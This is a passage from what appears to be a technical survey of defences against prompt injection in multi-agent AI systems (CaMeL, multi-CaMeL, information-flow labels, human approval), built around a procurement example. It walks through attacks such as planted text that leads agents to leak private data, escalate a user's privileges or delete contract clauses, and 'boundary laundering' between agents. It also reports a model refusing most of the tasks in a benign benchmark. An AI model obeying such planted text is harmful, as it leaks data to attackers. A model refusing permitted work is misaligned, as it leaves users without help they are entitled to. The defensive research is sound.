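Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every attack in the main set-up and often identified the planted text as suspicious. It did much worse in a version without an email agent, in which the planted text contained instructions to put the private numbers in the public table, where the attacker could read them. This attack succeeded about once in every 9 to 12 queries if the attacker knew the layout, and once in every 78 to 500 otherwise, depending on the size of the database.

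The wording and persuasion tactics were almost identical in both versions. Naik and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model wary of unfamiliar email addresses, like those in phishing, but they haven't tested this. A company that tried only email attacks would have concluded that the model was safe. A test of the purchase should also include less obvious sinks, such as the contract file, which the supplier eventually reads.

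The researchers also mixed the most resistant model with the most vulnerable one. With GPT-4.1 mini in the database and email agents and Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator, an attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 queries. With the models swapped, attacks failed in four of six conditions and needed at least 84 queries in the other two. In the first setup, GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instructions in a way that obscured their purpose, so Claude Sonnet 4 never received the suspicious wording.

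Putting the best model in charge and using cheaper ones to read documents is therefore not enough. Naik and colleagues recommend a filter at every step, but a filter placed after the first agent has the same problem as the orchestrator. In the purchase, the agents that read bids need to resist injection at least as well as the agent that coordinates them, and any filter should examine a bid before a model rewords it.

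### How soon a rare failure happens

Naik and colleagues warn that a success rate of 1 in 500 could leak sensitive data within five days in a company of 100 people. The estimate works if each person makes one query a day, because that gives 500 queries in five days and one expected success. It's an average, so the leak could come earlier or later. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one leak in that time is

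$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{500} \approx 63\%,$$

and it rises to about 86% after ten days.

The estimate is pessimistic in assuming that every query comes from someone with access to the private table and makes the agent read the planted text. If only ten of the 100 people have that access, 500 relevant queries would take 50 days. But the attacker can wait, because the text stays in the table without further work. At the rate for GPT-4.1 mini, a leak would take only a few queries.

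### A product whose agents recruited one another

AppOmni, a security-monitoring company, found a similar weakness in Now Assist, an AI product from the business-software company ServiceNow. Agents in Now Assist can find and call on one another when they can't finish a task alone. By default, agents published to the same channel join the same team, and every agent on a team can discover the others. According to AppOmni, many administrators don't realise this.

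Aaron Costello, who then led AppOmni's security research, set up two of the product's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One sorts and summarises support tickets, and the other can read, create and change records. Costello also created a low-privilege user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and used this account to file a ticket with hostile instructions in its description.

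When the administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket, that agent recruited the record-changing agent. Together they copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker, a low-privilege user, could read them. Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to promote a malicious user to administrator and to send record contents out by email.

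ServiceNow replied that the product was behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello, who also called this "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". AppOmni recommends requiring a person to approve each use of a tool that changes records or sends email, and putting agents in separate teams by task so that a harmless one can't reach a powerful one. It also advises monitoring agents for unexpected behaviour, and sells a product that does this. Separating the teams seems the best first step, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the attack. In the purchase, procurement shouldn't automatically discover agents that are added to the system.

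### Planning without reading the untrusted text

Filters and training try to make a model recognise hostile text. A more reliable approach is to keep that text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models and a piece of ordinary software:

- The privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text.
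- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.
- The controller runs the tool calls and stores their results under variable names.

Suppose a manager asks for a summary of a bid. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the bid and store it as VAR1, have the quarantined model summarise VAR1 and store the result as VAR2, and then display VAR2. The controller fills in the real text only where the quarantined model or the manager needs it. Hidden instructions in the bid may distort the summary, but they can't make the privileged model send an email, because that model receives only the names VAR1 and VAR2.

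Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only when that output is one of a few fixed categories and the controller has checked that it is on the list. Fixed fields in a handoff are safe to read for the same reason. Willison warns against feeding one model's output into another, since the output can carry the injection with it. He calls the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake can let untrusted text through.

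The pattern also has a gap that Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. Suppose procurement has to send delivery questions to the contact person at the 480,000-euro bidder. The privileged model plans the steps correctly, and the quarantined model searches the three bids for the address. Hidden text in the 510,000-euro bid could make that model return the rival supplier's address instead. Every step then runs as planned, but the questions about one supplier's bid go to its rival.

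DeepMind's system, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before anyone opens the bids. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values depend on which others. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a security policy. The address depends on the bids, so a policy could require it to match the company's supplier register. If it didn't match, the interpreter would stop the letter or ask a manager.

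Someone has to write and maintain these policies, a limitation DeepMind's researchers acknowledge. As with AirGapAgent, frequent approval requests could also lead people to grant them without much thought.

### Three protected agents that still fail together

CaMeL protects a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) examined several CaMeL agents working together and found that the protection doesn't extend to the whole system.

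Their example has an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asks the agents to send a colleague, Julie, a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The database contains a planted instruction to also email the applicants' data to an outside address.

The database agent fetches the records without showing them to its planning model. The orchestrator receives the records as a variable, and its quarantined model summarises them. Neither agent's plan changes, so CaMeL has worked in both. Then the orchestrator's program puts the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request and shows it to its planning model, which reads the planted instruction as part of the task and writes a plan to message Julie and email the data to the attacker.

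Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because text that one agent treats as untrusted reaches the next as a trusted instruction. No agent broke its own rules, and the notification agent could not tell that part of its request came from a database.

Protecting agents individually does stop some attacks. OMNI-LEAK depends on the database agent fetching private data that its plan didn't include, and CaMeL prevents that fetch. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tried the attack against agents running CaMeL, all five attempts failed. Five attempts are too few to prove much, since an attack that works once in six tries would fail five times in a row about 40% of the time. CaMeL's design is stronger evidence because it gives the planted text no way to add a database query.

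### When the guarantee must break

The failure isn't peculiar to this example. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that it can occur in almost any hierarchy of general-purpose agents. They describe a system as

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{A}, H, \mathcal{T}),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of agents, $H$ is a tree showing which agent may call which, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools. A parent calls a child as it would call a tool, and the child treats the parent as its user. A system has control-flow integrity if it can take only the steps in a plan that trusted information has fixed, such as the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. Untrusted data may affect which planned step comes next, but it can't add a new one.

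The theorem assumes that agents accept a wide enough range of instructions:

1. For every tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
2. For any two tools an agent has, some instruction makes it call one and then call the other with input that depends on the first result. The second tool can be another agent, or the same tool again.

If these assumptions hold, a system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it on its own.

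The proof considers an agent that can use such a tool, such as procurement, which opens bids in the purchase. If procurement has a helper, some instruction makes it open a bid and pass the text to the helper as part of a task, so the supplier's words help determine the helper's plan. If procurement has no helper, it must have a parent, here the orchestrator, because the system has at least two agents. The orchestrator can ask procurement for the contents of a bid, then call it again with a request that includes the answer. Procurement then receives the supplier's words as an instruction, although it had earlier handled them safely as data.

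The theorem shows that some instruction leads to this failure, not that every task does. A designer can also avoid it by making the agents less flexible. If procurement can report only "complete" or "incomplete", no instruction can make it return the text of a bid, so the theorem's first assumption fails. The purchase's orchestrator reads only a few such values from the status record, and this protection is one reason to keep the record that way. The legal agent needs more than this because its job is to read the winning bid.

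### Multi-CaMeL on a supplier's document

For agents that do need to exchange free text, Peters-Gill and colleagues developed multi-CaMeL, which gives every call from one agent to another two separate channels: a message for the instruction and variables for data. The called agent's planning model reads the message but doesn't see the data.

Suppose a manager wants to know whether the draft contract has the delivery date that the winning supplier offered. The supplier's delivery terms contain hidden text telling any agent that reads them to delete the penalty for late delivery. The check would run like this:

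1. The orchestrator's planning model sees the manager's request and descriptions of the other agents. It writes a program that gets the delivery terms from procurement and then asks legal to compare the dates.
2. Procurement's planning model receives the request for the terms and writes a program to open the document. The program returns the supplier's text to the orchestrator's program as a variable, with a record of where it came from. Neither planning model sees it.
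3. The orchestrator's program calls the legal agent, with the supplier's text only in the variables:

```
legal_agent(
    message="Compare the contract's delivery date "
            "with the date in the supplied document.",
    variables={"document": delivery_terms},
)
```

4. The legal agent's planning model reads the message and writes a program. It will extract the date from the document, compare it with the one in the contract, and write "ready" or "not ready" in the status record.
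5. The legal agent's quarantined model reads the supplier's text, including the hidden instruction. It has no tools, so it can't change the contract, and the plan has no step that deletes a clause.

With ordinary CaMeL, the orchestrator's program could have inserted the supplier's text into the message at step 3, and the legal agent's planning model would have treated the hidden instruction as part of its task. Multi-CaMeL's interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output, so the protection doesn't rely on the orchestrator's model following the rule.

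The guarantee holds because the rule applies at every call. The manager's request determines the orchestrator's plan. Since no message depends on untrusted data, that plan determines which instructions each child can receive, and those instructions determine the child's plan. Together, these plans form one plan for the whole system, and no supplier has written any part of it.

The record of where data came from also crosses the boundary, so a policy could still block the legal agent's program from later using something in the supplier's document as an email address.

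### What it prevented and what it cost

To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, an existing set of office, banking, Slack and travel tasks, some with prompt injections in the data. They divided the tools among two to four specialists under an orchestrator, and called the result MultiAgentDojo. Each model faced 949 attacked tasks under each form of protection:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
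|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past individual CaMeL did so by boundary laundering. The remaining success rate is low, partly because most of the attacks weren't designed to use boundary laundering, and an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it. A measured rate of 0.0% doesn't rule out a small true rate, but here the proof is a better reason for confidence than the count.

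The protection makes agents less useful. The researchers measured how many harmless tasks the agents completed on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks:

| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
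| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The MultiAgentDojo figures for Claude Fable 5 exclude the 52 of 97 tasks that the model refused, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. If refusals count as failures, its success rate is 69.1% without CaMeL and 52.6% with multi-CaMeL.

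Most of the loss comes from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, protecting each agent separately lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the total loss as modest for the strongest models. That's fair for GPT-5.5 on AssetOpsBench, where it lost 8 points, but it lost over 20 on MultiAgentDojo, and Claude Fable 5 lost over 20 on AssetOpsBench.

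The main reason is that each agent has to plan before it reads any data. An ordinary agent that opens a bid and finds a missing page can ask for it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. The planning model also needs the format of a tool's output in advance. In another kind of failure, a subagent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or a different machine, and the parent's program continued without detecting the error. In the purchase, the legal agent might check the contract against an older version of the supplier's terms and report that everything matches.

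For GPT-5.5, this test shows a downside and no benefit, since none of the attacks worked even without protection. But the attacks were a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people who adapted their attacks got past every frontier model. Multi-CaMeL makes the most sense where outsiders have a strong reason to keep trying new attacks, and a supplier competing for a 500,000-euro contract may well have one.

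### Data can still choose among planned branches

Both CaMeL and multi-CaMeL let untrusted data determine which part of a plan runs. In the contract check, the supplier's hidden text could make the quarantined model return the wrong delivery date, and the program would then write "ready" instead of "not ready". The text wouldn't have added a step, because the plan already included both results.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) named this *branch steering*. In the paper, agents operate a computer through its screen, and an attacker can use a fake button to make them choose a dangerous but valid path. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without data policies, so their 0.0% result doesn't cover attacks that only redirect data within a plan.

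In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) report that the weakness is easy to exploit. Fixing the agent's plan in advance, as CaMeL-style agents do, hardly helped. Across 74 attack configurations, branch steering succeeded 87.8% of the time against a CaMeL-style agent and 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent.

Their own system, COBRA, also sets limits for each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. The limits specify which sites and tools the branch may use and, where the system knows enough about a site, which values it may send. Software outside the models then checks every outgoing web request and tool call. If the only source for an important value is untrusted, COBRA asks the user to supply it. Attack success fell to 0%, and the system kept 97% of its performance on harmless tasks.

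Such limits would work well for a payment, because the branch that prepares it could accept only the registered account and the agreed price, whatever the supplier's invoice says. They help less with the contract check, because "ready" is a permitted value on one branch and the limits can't establish whether the dates match. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA doesn't verify whether the condition that selects a branch is true. The company could avoid the problem by having suppliers enter the delivery date in a form, so that ordinary software compares the dates and no model has to extract one. Otherwise, the manager who signs the contract has to check that the dates match.

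The current interpreter can also fail to track this kind of influence, as Garby, Gordon and Sands found in 2026 for the original CaMeL. Suppose a program starts with the value "ready" and changes it to "not ready" only if the supplier's date is late. If the date appears to be on time, the value stays "ready", and the interpreter may still label it as trusted even though it depended on the date. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of this interpreter, so its rule about messages can fail in such cases until the flaw is fixed.

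### Agents outside a hierarchy

The proof for multi-CaMeL covers only trees, in which each agent below the top has one parent and agents communicate only through calls and replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues think they could extend it to an agent with several parents, as long as each new parent starts a fresh conversation with it. If the agent kept its history, supplier text from one task could influence its plan for the next.

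Agents that write to one another directly, use message queues or share a memory are harder to protect, because there may be no single parent and no clear point at which to separate instructions from data. The researchers propose the general principle that passing information between these agents should never make it more trusted, but they haven't proved that a particular design achieves this.

The purchase isn't a pure tree either, because the legal agent writes to a colleague when it asks procurement to get an insurance certificate. The company could send the request through the orchestrator, with the details in variables that the orchestrator's planning model never reads. But the orchestrator's interpreter would then handle confidential data and need the same protection as a reference monitor. For a request with four predictable fields, sending the fields directly to procurement is simpler.

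The status record is also a shared memory, so if it had a comments box, text from a bid could reach all four agents through it.

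## Tracking sensitive data through the workflow and approving its release

When the legal agent drafts a contract clause after reading the privileged advice, the clause is new data and needs its own sensitivity label. Information-flow control computes the label for each new piece of data from the labels of its inputs, and software checks that label before the data leaves.

### Labels, joins and the check at a sink

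In 1976, Dorothy Denning modeled security labels as a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Data made from two sources carries the join of their labels.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to AI agents with a label in two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, so a join keeps only the readers on both lists. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. With $R$ for the readers and $t$ for the trust level, where untrusted counts as lower,

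$$(R_1, t_1) \sqcup (R_2, t_2) = (R_1 \cap R_2,\ \min(t_1, t_2)).$$

At the sinks, the reference monitor then allows a message to go out only if every recipient is on the message's reader list. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and the details that matter come from trusted data.

When one tool both reads and sends data, the monitor has to account for what the tool will read before allowing the call. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in a single call. If the monitor checked only the agent's label before the call, it would allow the email, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. The paper's system adds the ledger's label first and then checks the recipient. It also checks the tool's actual output before the agent can see it,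 in case the tool's description was wrong.

### Following the labels through the purchase

Suppliers A, B and C bid 455,000, 480,000 and 510,000 euros, respectively. The table below includes only outside readers to keep the lists short.

| Step | What the agent has read by then | Outsiders who may read its output | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator starts the purchase | The published request for bids | A, B and C | Trusted |
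| Procurement opens B's bid | The request, B's bid | B | Untrusted |
| Procurement opens the other bids | The request, all three bids | Nobody | Untrusted |
| Finance compares the price with the ceiling | B's price, the ceiling | Nobody | Untrusted |
| Legal checks the contract | B's bid, the draft, the privileged advice | Nobody | Untrusted |
| The orchestrator reads "price fits" and "contract ready" | The request, the entries from finance and legal | Nobody | Untrusted |

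At the start, the orchestrator could remind a supplier of the deadline without breaking the label rules. After the last step, it can't send any supplier anything, even a thank-you note, because whatever it writes now carries the labels of the ceiling and the advice. The access matrix already bars the orchestrator from writing to suppliers, but the labels still matter because its next assignment to procurement carries them too, as would any letter procurement wrote after reading it.

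Procurement is blocked even earlier. Once it has read two rival bids, it may not write to either bidder, because neither may see the other's bid. Finance can't prepare the payment, because the price came from a supplier and is therefore untrusted. Under the stricter reader lists of the access matrix, "price fits" couldn't even go into the status record, because procurement reads that record and may not learn anything derived from the ceiling.

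So a company that followed the rules strictly would never buy anything. The gradual spread of restrictive labels is called label creep. The company can slow it by exposing agents to less data, and it can authorise exceptions. An exception to the confidentiality rules is called declassification, and an exception to the integrity rules is called endorsement, which means deciding to treat particular untrusted data as trusted.

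### Why a language model spreads labels so widely

In an ordinary program, software can often determine that a total depends on two variables and not on a third. But a language model's output may depend on anything in its context window. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, the output must carry the labels of all its inputs, and warns that every piece of data then ends up with every label. It suggests research into measuring how much each input contributes, for example by removing one and checking whether the agent's actions change.

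One existing method narrows the label somewhat. As Costa and colleagues describe it, Siddiqui and others first work out which messages influenced an answer, then generate the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer needs only those messages' labels, because the model had no other input. The company could use this for routine letters. If a question to B about delivery depends only on B's bid, a fresh model given only B's bid can write it, and the reader check lets it go to B. A letter that negotiates on price after a comparison of all three bids can't be released this way.

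### Hiding data so that the agent's label stays low

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent that keeps its label less strict by not reading everything its tools return. It hides a result in a variable, as in Willison's dual-model pattern, only if reading that result would make the agent's label stricter. It decides this field by field, so an email's date can stay visible while its body is hidden.

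If the model's next step depends on a hidden value, it can either open the variable and take on its label, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the value in a restricted format. FIDES records the format in the answer's label and ranks formats by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text. A policy can then allow an action based on an untrusted yes or no but block one based on untrusted free text.

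In the purchase example, "price fits" would arrive labelled as confidential, untrusted and limited to yes or no. A policy could let the orchestrator read it without restricting what the orchestrator writes afterwards. This would still declassify a small amount of information, and somebody has to authorise that.

The guarantee covers only data that flows directly into a message. Suppose procurement writes to B only when finance answers yes. The message may contain nothing from the budget file, but B can infer from receiving it that B's price fits the budget. Preventing this inference would require blocking nearly every outgoing message after an agent reads confidential data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

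They tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo. Without label checks, an ordinary agent fell for 152 injections and FIDES for 21. With the checks on, neither fell for any. The checks alone therefore provided the security, and hiding data mainly recovered some of the lost usefulness:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
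| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where most tools may run on untrusted data and GPT-4o struggled to use variables correctly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES reached 68% on these tasks. Many failures on banking tasks were intended, since those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The test hid data only for integrity reasons and left out the restricted answer formats, so it gives little evidence on how well FIDES would handle a budget ceiling.

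### Carrying labels from one agent to the next

Labels are of little use in a separated system if they disappear at a handoff. Suppose the legal agent reads the advice, the orchestrator shortens its report, and procurement puts the result in a letter. Each step looks reasonable by itself. Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, built a defence for this situation. (An unrelated protocol, *SAFEFLOW* (2025), has almost the same name.)

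Of SafeFlow's seven labels, two mark protected sources, four mark dangerous sinks such as external sending, and one marks attempts to override the agents' instructions. When an agent delegates, sends, rewrites or summarises something, software copies the labels to the result. Agents can prepare a dangerous action, such as an email to an outsider, but SafeFlow holds the action until it can examine the whole path that led there. It releases the action only if the task needs it and authorises that particular target, and the path matches no forbidden pattern. A model may point to evidence for these conditions but can't remove a label.

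Dai and colleagues ran 440 harmful workflows from four existing benchmarks. The attacks succeeded 69.3% of the time without a defence and 12.7% with SafeFlow, while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 91%. When agents passed on only three of the seven labels, attack success rose to 22.8%. When attackers disguised the source, the path or the target, attacks succeeded between 20.9% and 24.5% of the time.

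SafeFlow lets through far more than FIDES, partly because the tests differ and partly because it depends on a model to recognise what is sensitive. If that model misses a source, the later rules won't apply to the data from it. Reading and sending can also look unrelated if the software fails to log a step between them. In the purchase, the company can avoid the labelling problem because it knows in advance that the ceiling and the advice are confidential. The document store can attach those labels whenever an agent opens the file.

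### How the layout of a system affects label creep

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how much a designer can achieve just by arranging the agents differently. They simulated 1,000 random tasks, each with 20 tool calls, some of which depended on the results of others. They divided the calls among five agents and marked some of the calls as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received or passed on its result, kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task.

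They compared ten layouts. In a mesh every agent has a link to every other, in a ring each has two neighbours, and in a star everything passes through a hub. The other seven were a hierarchy, five random networks, and an ideal layout with exactly the links each task needed. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it.

Denser layouts lost less usefulness. Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between density (the share of possible direct links that exist) and lost usefulness was −0.96. Hubs increased the loss, because a hub that relays one sensitive result passes the label on with everything it relays later. With four sensitive calls per task, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal layout, the hierarchy 4 and the ring 3, while the mesh lost no more than the ideal.

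Using more agents also reduced the spread of sensitive data, since each context window holds less. But someone has to watch the links between agents, and a mesh of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ links. Going from five agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the spread in every layout and added no links.

Gregory and colleagues did not run a language model. Their measure is also a proxy, because a tool call under a sensitive label may still be permitted and useful. The correlation rests on only nine layouts, so its direction is more informative than its exact size. The direction is plausible because it follows from how labels join.

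The result on grouping is the most useful one for the purchase, since it supports keeping the ceiling and bank details with finance and the advice with legal. The result on hubs is harder to apply. The purchase's hub is an orchestrator that reads only a few status values, whereas the simulated hub relays full results and nobody can declassify anything. Adding direct links would also have a drawback that the simulation leaves out. The multi-agent version of CaMeL is proven to protect against injected instructions only when the agents are arranged in a tree, so a mesh would lose that guarantee. Declassifying the status values seems better than adding links, and some declassification is necessary anyway, because even the ideal layout lost some usefulness.

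### Planning so that fewer actions need approval

An agent that knows the rules can often choose actions they allow. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that gives the planning model the label of its own context and the policy for each tool. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs the contents and which tool calls will follow.

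Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse content before the agent reads it. Suppose a harmless email contains ten chores, each requiring a protected action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and a person has to approve each action. If the person endorses the email first, that one decision covers all ten actions. When no protected action will follow, the agent can read the email without asking.

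Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals agents needed on the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average per run of the benchmark. Label checks reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES to 18.8. Prudentia needed slightly fewer than FIDES, and it completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Prudentia's gain over FIDES was larger with o4-mini, where approvals fell from 36.8 to 19.2, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

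Part of the saving comes from a lenient policy. Prudentia lets a tool send data out if all recipients may read the data or if the agent is working only from trusted data. This prevents theft through injected instructions, but it doesn't prevent over-disclosure. A finance agent that has opened only the company's own budget file is working from trusted data, so the policy would let it email the ceiling to a supplier by mistake. The company should always check that recipients are allowed to read the ceiling before it is sent, even though this means more requests for approval.

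*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to the command line, where it is hard to tell what a command will do until it runs. FlowSh keeps a command's file changes in a separate layer, tracks which files the command read, and asks a person only if the result breaks a policy. It blocks forbidden network requests before they leave because they can't be undone. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked about everything it couldn't guarantee to be safe, FlowSh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of terminal tasks. Its task completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively.

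### Declassification as a procedure

Once a label blocks a message, reading more data cannot unblock it, because joining labels can only shorten the list of permitted readers. Kravchenko and colleagues prove this for their system. If the data has a full label, the message can go out only if someone with authority approves that call, or if approved software makes a cleaned version of the data, for example by deleting the names.

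Whoever is responsible for restricted data should have the authority to approve its release. In the purchase, the head of legal could release something derived from the privileged advice, and the managers who set the ceiling could release something derived from the ceiling. A letter that draws on both sources needs approval from the head of legal and those managers. The buyer who wants the letter sent has no authority to release material from either source.

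The owner can approve a rule in advance for predictable releases. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a declassifier is trusted code. A model may propose a value, but the code standardizes it, checks it against trusted records and releases it to one named field. Suitable values include a time interval or an item from a short list, while a free-text explanation stays restricted. The legal agent's request for an insurance certificate is well suited to such a rule. Its four fields carry the advice label because the agent has read the advice, but the head of legal could approve a rule that releases those fields, with their permitted values, to the preferred supplier.

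Other letters need a decision each time. Kolluri and colleagues don't let their agent ask for a general declassification, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation. In APPA, an approval covers one exact call and doesn't change the agent's label, so the next letter needs its own approval. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly ties each release to the sender, the sink, the content, the versions of the source data and the policy in force.

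The approver needs to see the final letter, its recipient, the labels that caused the block, and where the restricted data came from. An agent's description of the letter is a poor substitute because hidden text in a bid could have influenced it. Kolluri and colleagues point out that attackers can't alter the labels, which makes them good to display. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a person who sees only a command to install a comparison program approves it, while FlowSh would show the same person that the program might send out a confidential design document.

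Many systems handle approval outside the workflow, for instance in a separate ticketing tool. *Guarded Commits* (2026) warns that the log may then show the outcome but not the evidence the person reviewed. It proposes recording the decision inside the workflow and blocking the action until the decision exists. Its experiments show that this is feasible, without comparing it with an approval system already in use. A record for one letter in the purchase might look like this:

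| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | Procurement agent |
| Content | The full letter asking B to accept a revised liability clause |
| Recipient | B's address in the supplier register |
| Reason for the block | The clause comes from an agent that has read the privileged advice |
| Source versions | Draft contract 7, B's bid as submitted |
| Shown to the approver | The letter, the recipient, the labels and their sources |
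| Decision | Approved by the head of legal, 4 March |
| Valid for | Sending this letter once |

The source versions matter because approvals can become outdated. Zhou and Zhang note that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval can invalidate a message already waiting to go out. If legal revises the draft before the letter is sent, the system should ask for approval again.

### Why "yes" is not the same as approval

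A yes or no from another agent can't replace this approval, because restricting an answer's format doesn't give its source any authority. If procurement asks the legal agent whether the letter may go to B, an attacker who can flip the answer gets the letter released.

Kravchenko and colleagues make the same point about their own design, in which a temporary helper agent reads untrusted data and returns one value from a fixed list. A manipulated helper can still choose a false value from the list. The legal agent has read B's bid, so text hidden in the bid could persuade it to answer yes.

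Even an honest answer from the legal agent wouldn't count as approval, because Zhou and Zhang define an approval as explicit confirmation from the user or a designated reviewer, and the agent is neither. It can supply evidence, for example that the clause matches version 7, but permission to disclose the clause has to come from the head of legal or from a rule the head of legal has approved.

### People, fixed rules and model judges

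People can judge situations that no rule anticipated, but they tire. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The falling attention is more worrying than the approval rate, since most requests are probably harmless and an attacker's request would arrive among them. It also weakens the security results for Prudentia, which assume that a person always stops a harmful action when asked to approve it. A purchase with three suppliers may produce only a handful of letters, which a manager can read properly, but a company making hundreds of purchases a week couldn't rely on such careful reading.

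Fixed rules apply the same way every time, but they also block legitimate work. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and SPA then checks every step against the labels. SPA rejects a plan that breaks a rule and doesn't let the model try again, so an attacker can't use repeated refusals to find a way through. Stored results keep their labels, so if an agent saves a fraudulent invoice on Monday, the account number is still untrusted when someone asks the agent to pay the invoice on Tuesday. On AgentDojo, the label rules reduced attack success to 0%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because ordinary tasks often have to act on outside information.

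APPA shows that rules can do better when a refusal comes with an approved way to proceed. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks in its tests, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Those results depend on someone registering suitable exceptions beforehand, and an overly broad exception would let data out without breaking any rule.

A model can check a letter's meaning without the boredom that can affect a human reviewer. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate model call as the declassifier. It receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and is supposed to allow the output only if the two are unrelated in meaning. This could catch a paraphrase that a search for exact values would miss. The test wouldn't suit a letter to B about B's own bid, because that letter would necessarily be related to a protected record.

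The evidence for relying on model judges is weak. In Dai and colleagues' tests, three defences that used models to screen prompts and actions still let 27.5%, 30.0% and 45.7% of attacks succeed. The tests somewhat favour SafeFlow, because the other defences didn't use the record of what had passed between agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a model judge is an unpredictable reference monitor with no exact specification to test it against, and that attackers can write text to fool it, as they can with other models.

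Researchers disagree about how much power to give a model that judges whether sensitive data can be released. APPA lets the model approve releases within preset limits. *Agent libOS* lets it block a release or refer it to someone else, but never approve one. The stricter arrangement is safer for secrets that outsiders would pay to learn, because even if an attacker fools the model, the release still needs approval from a rule or a person. An objection made without good reason only delays the release.

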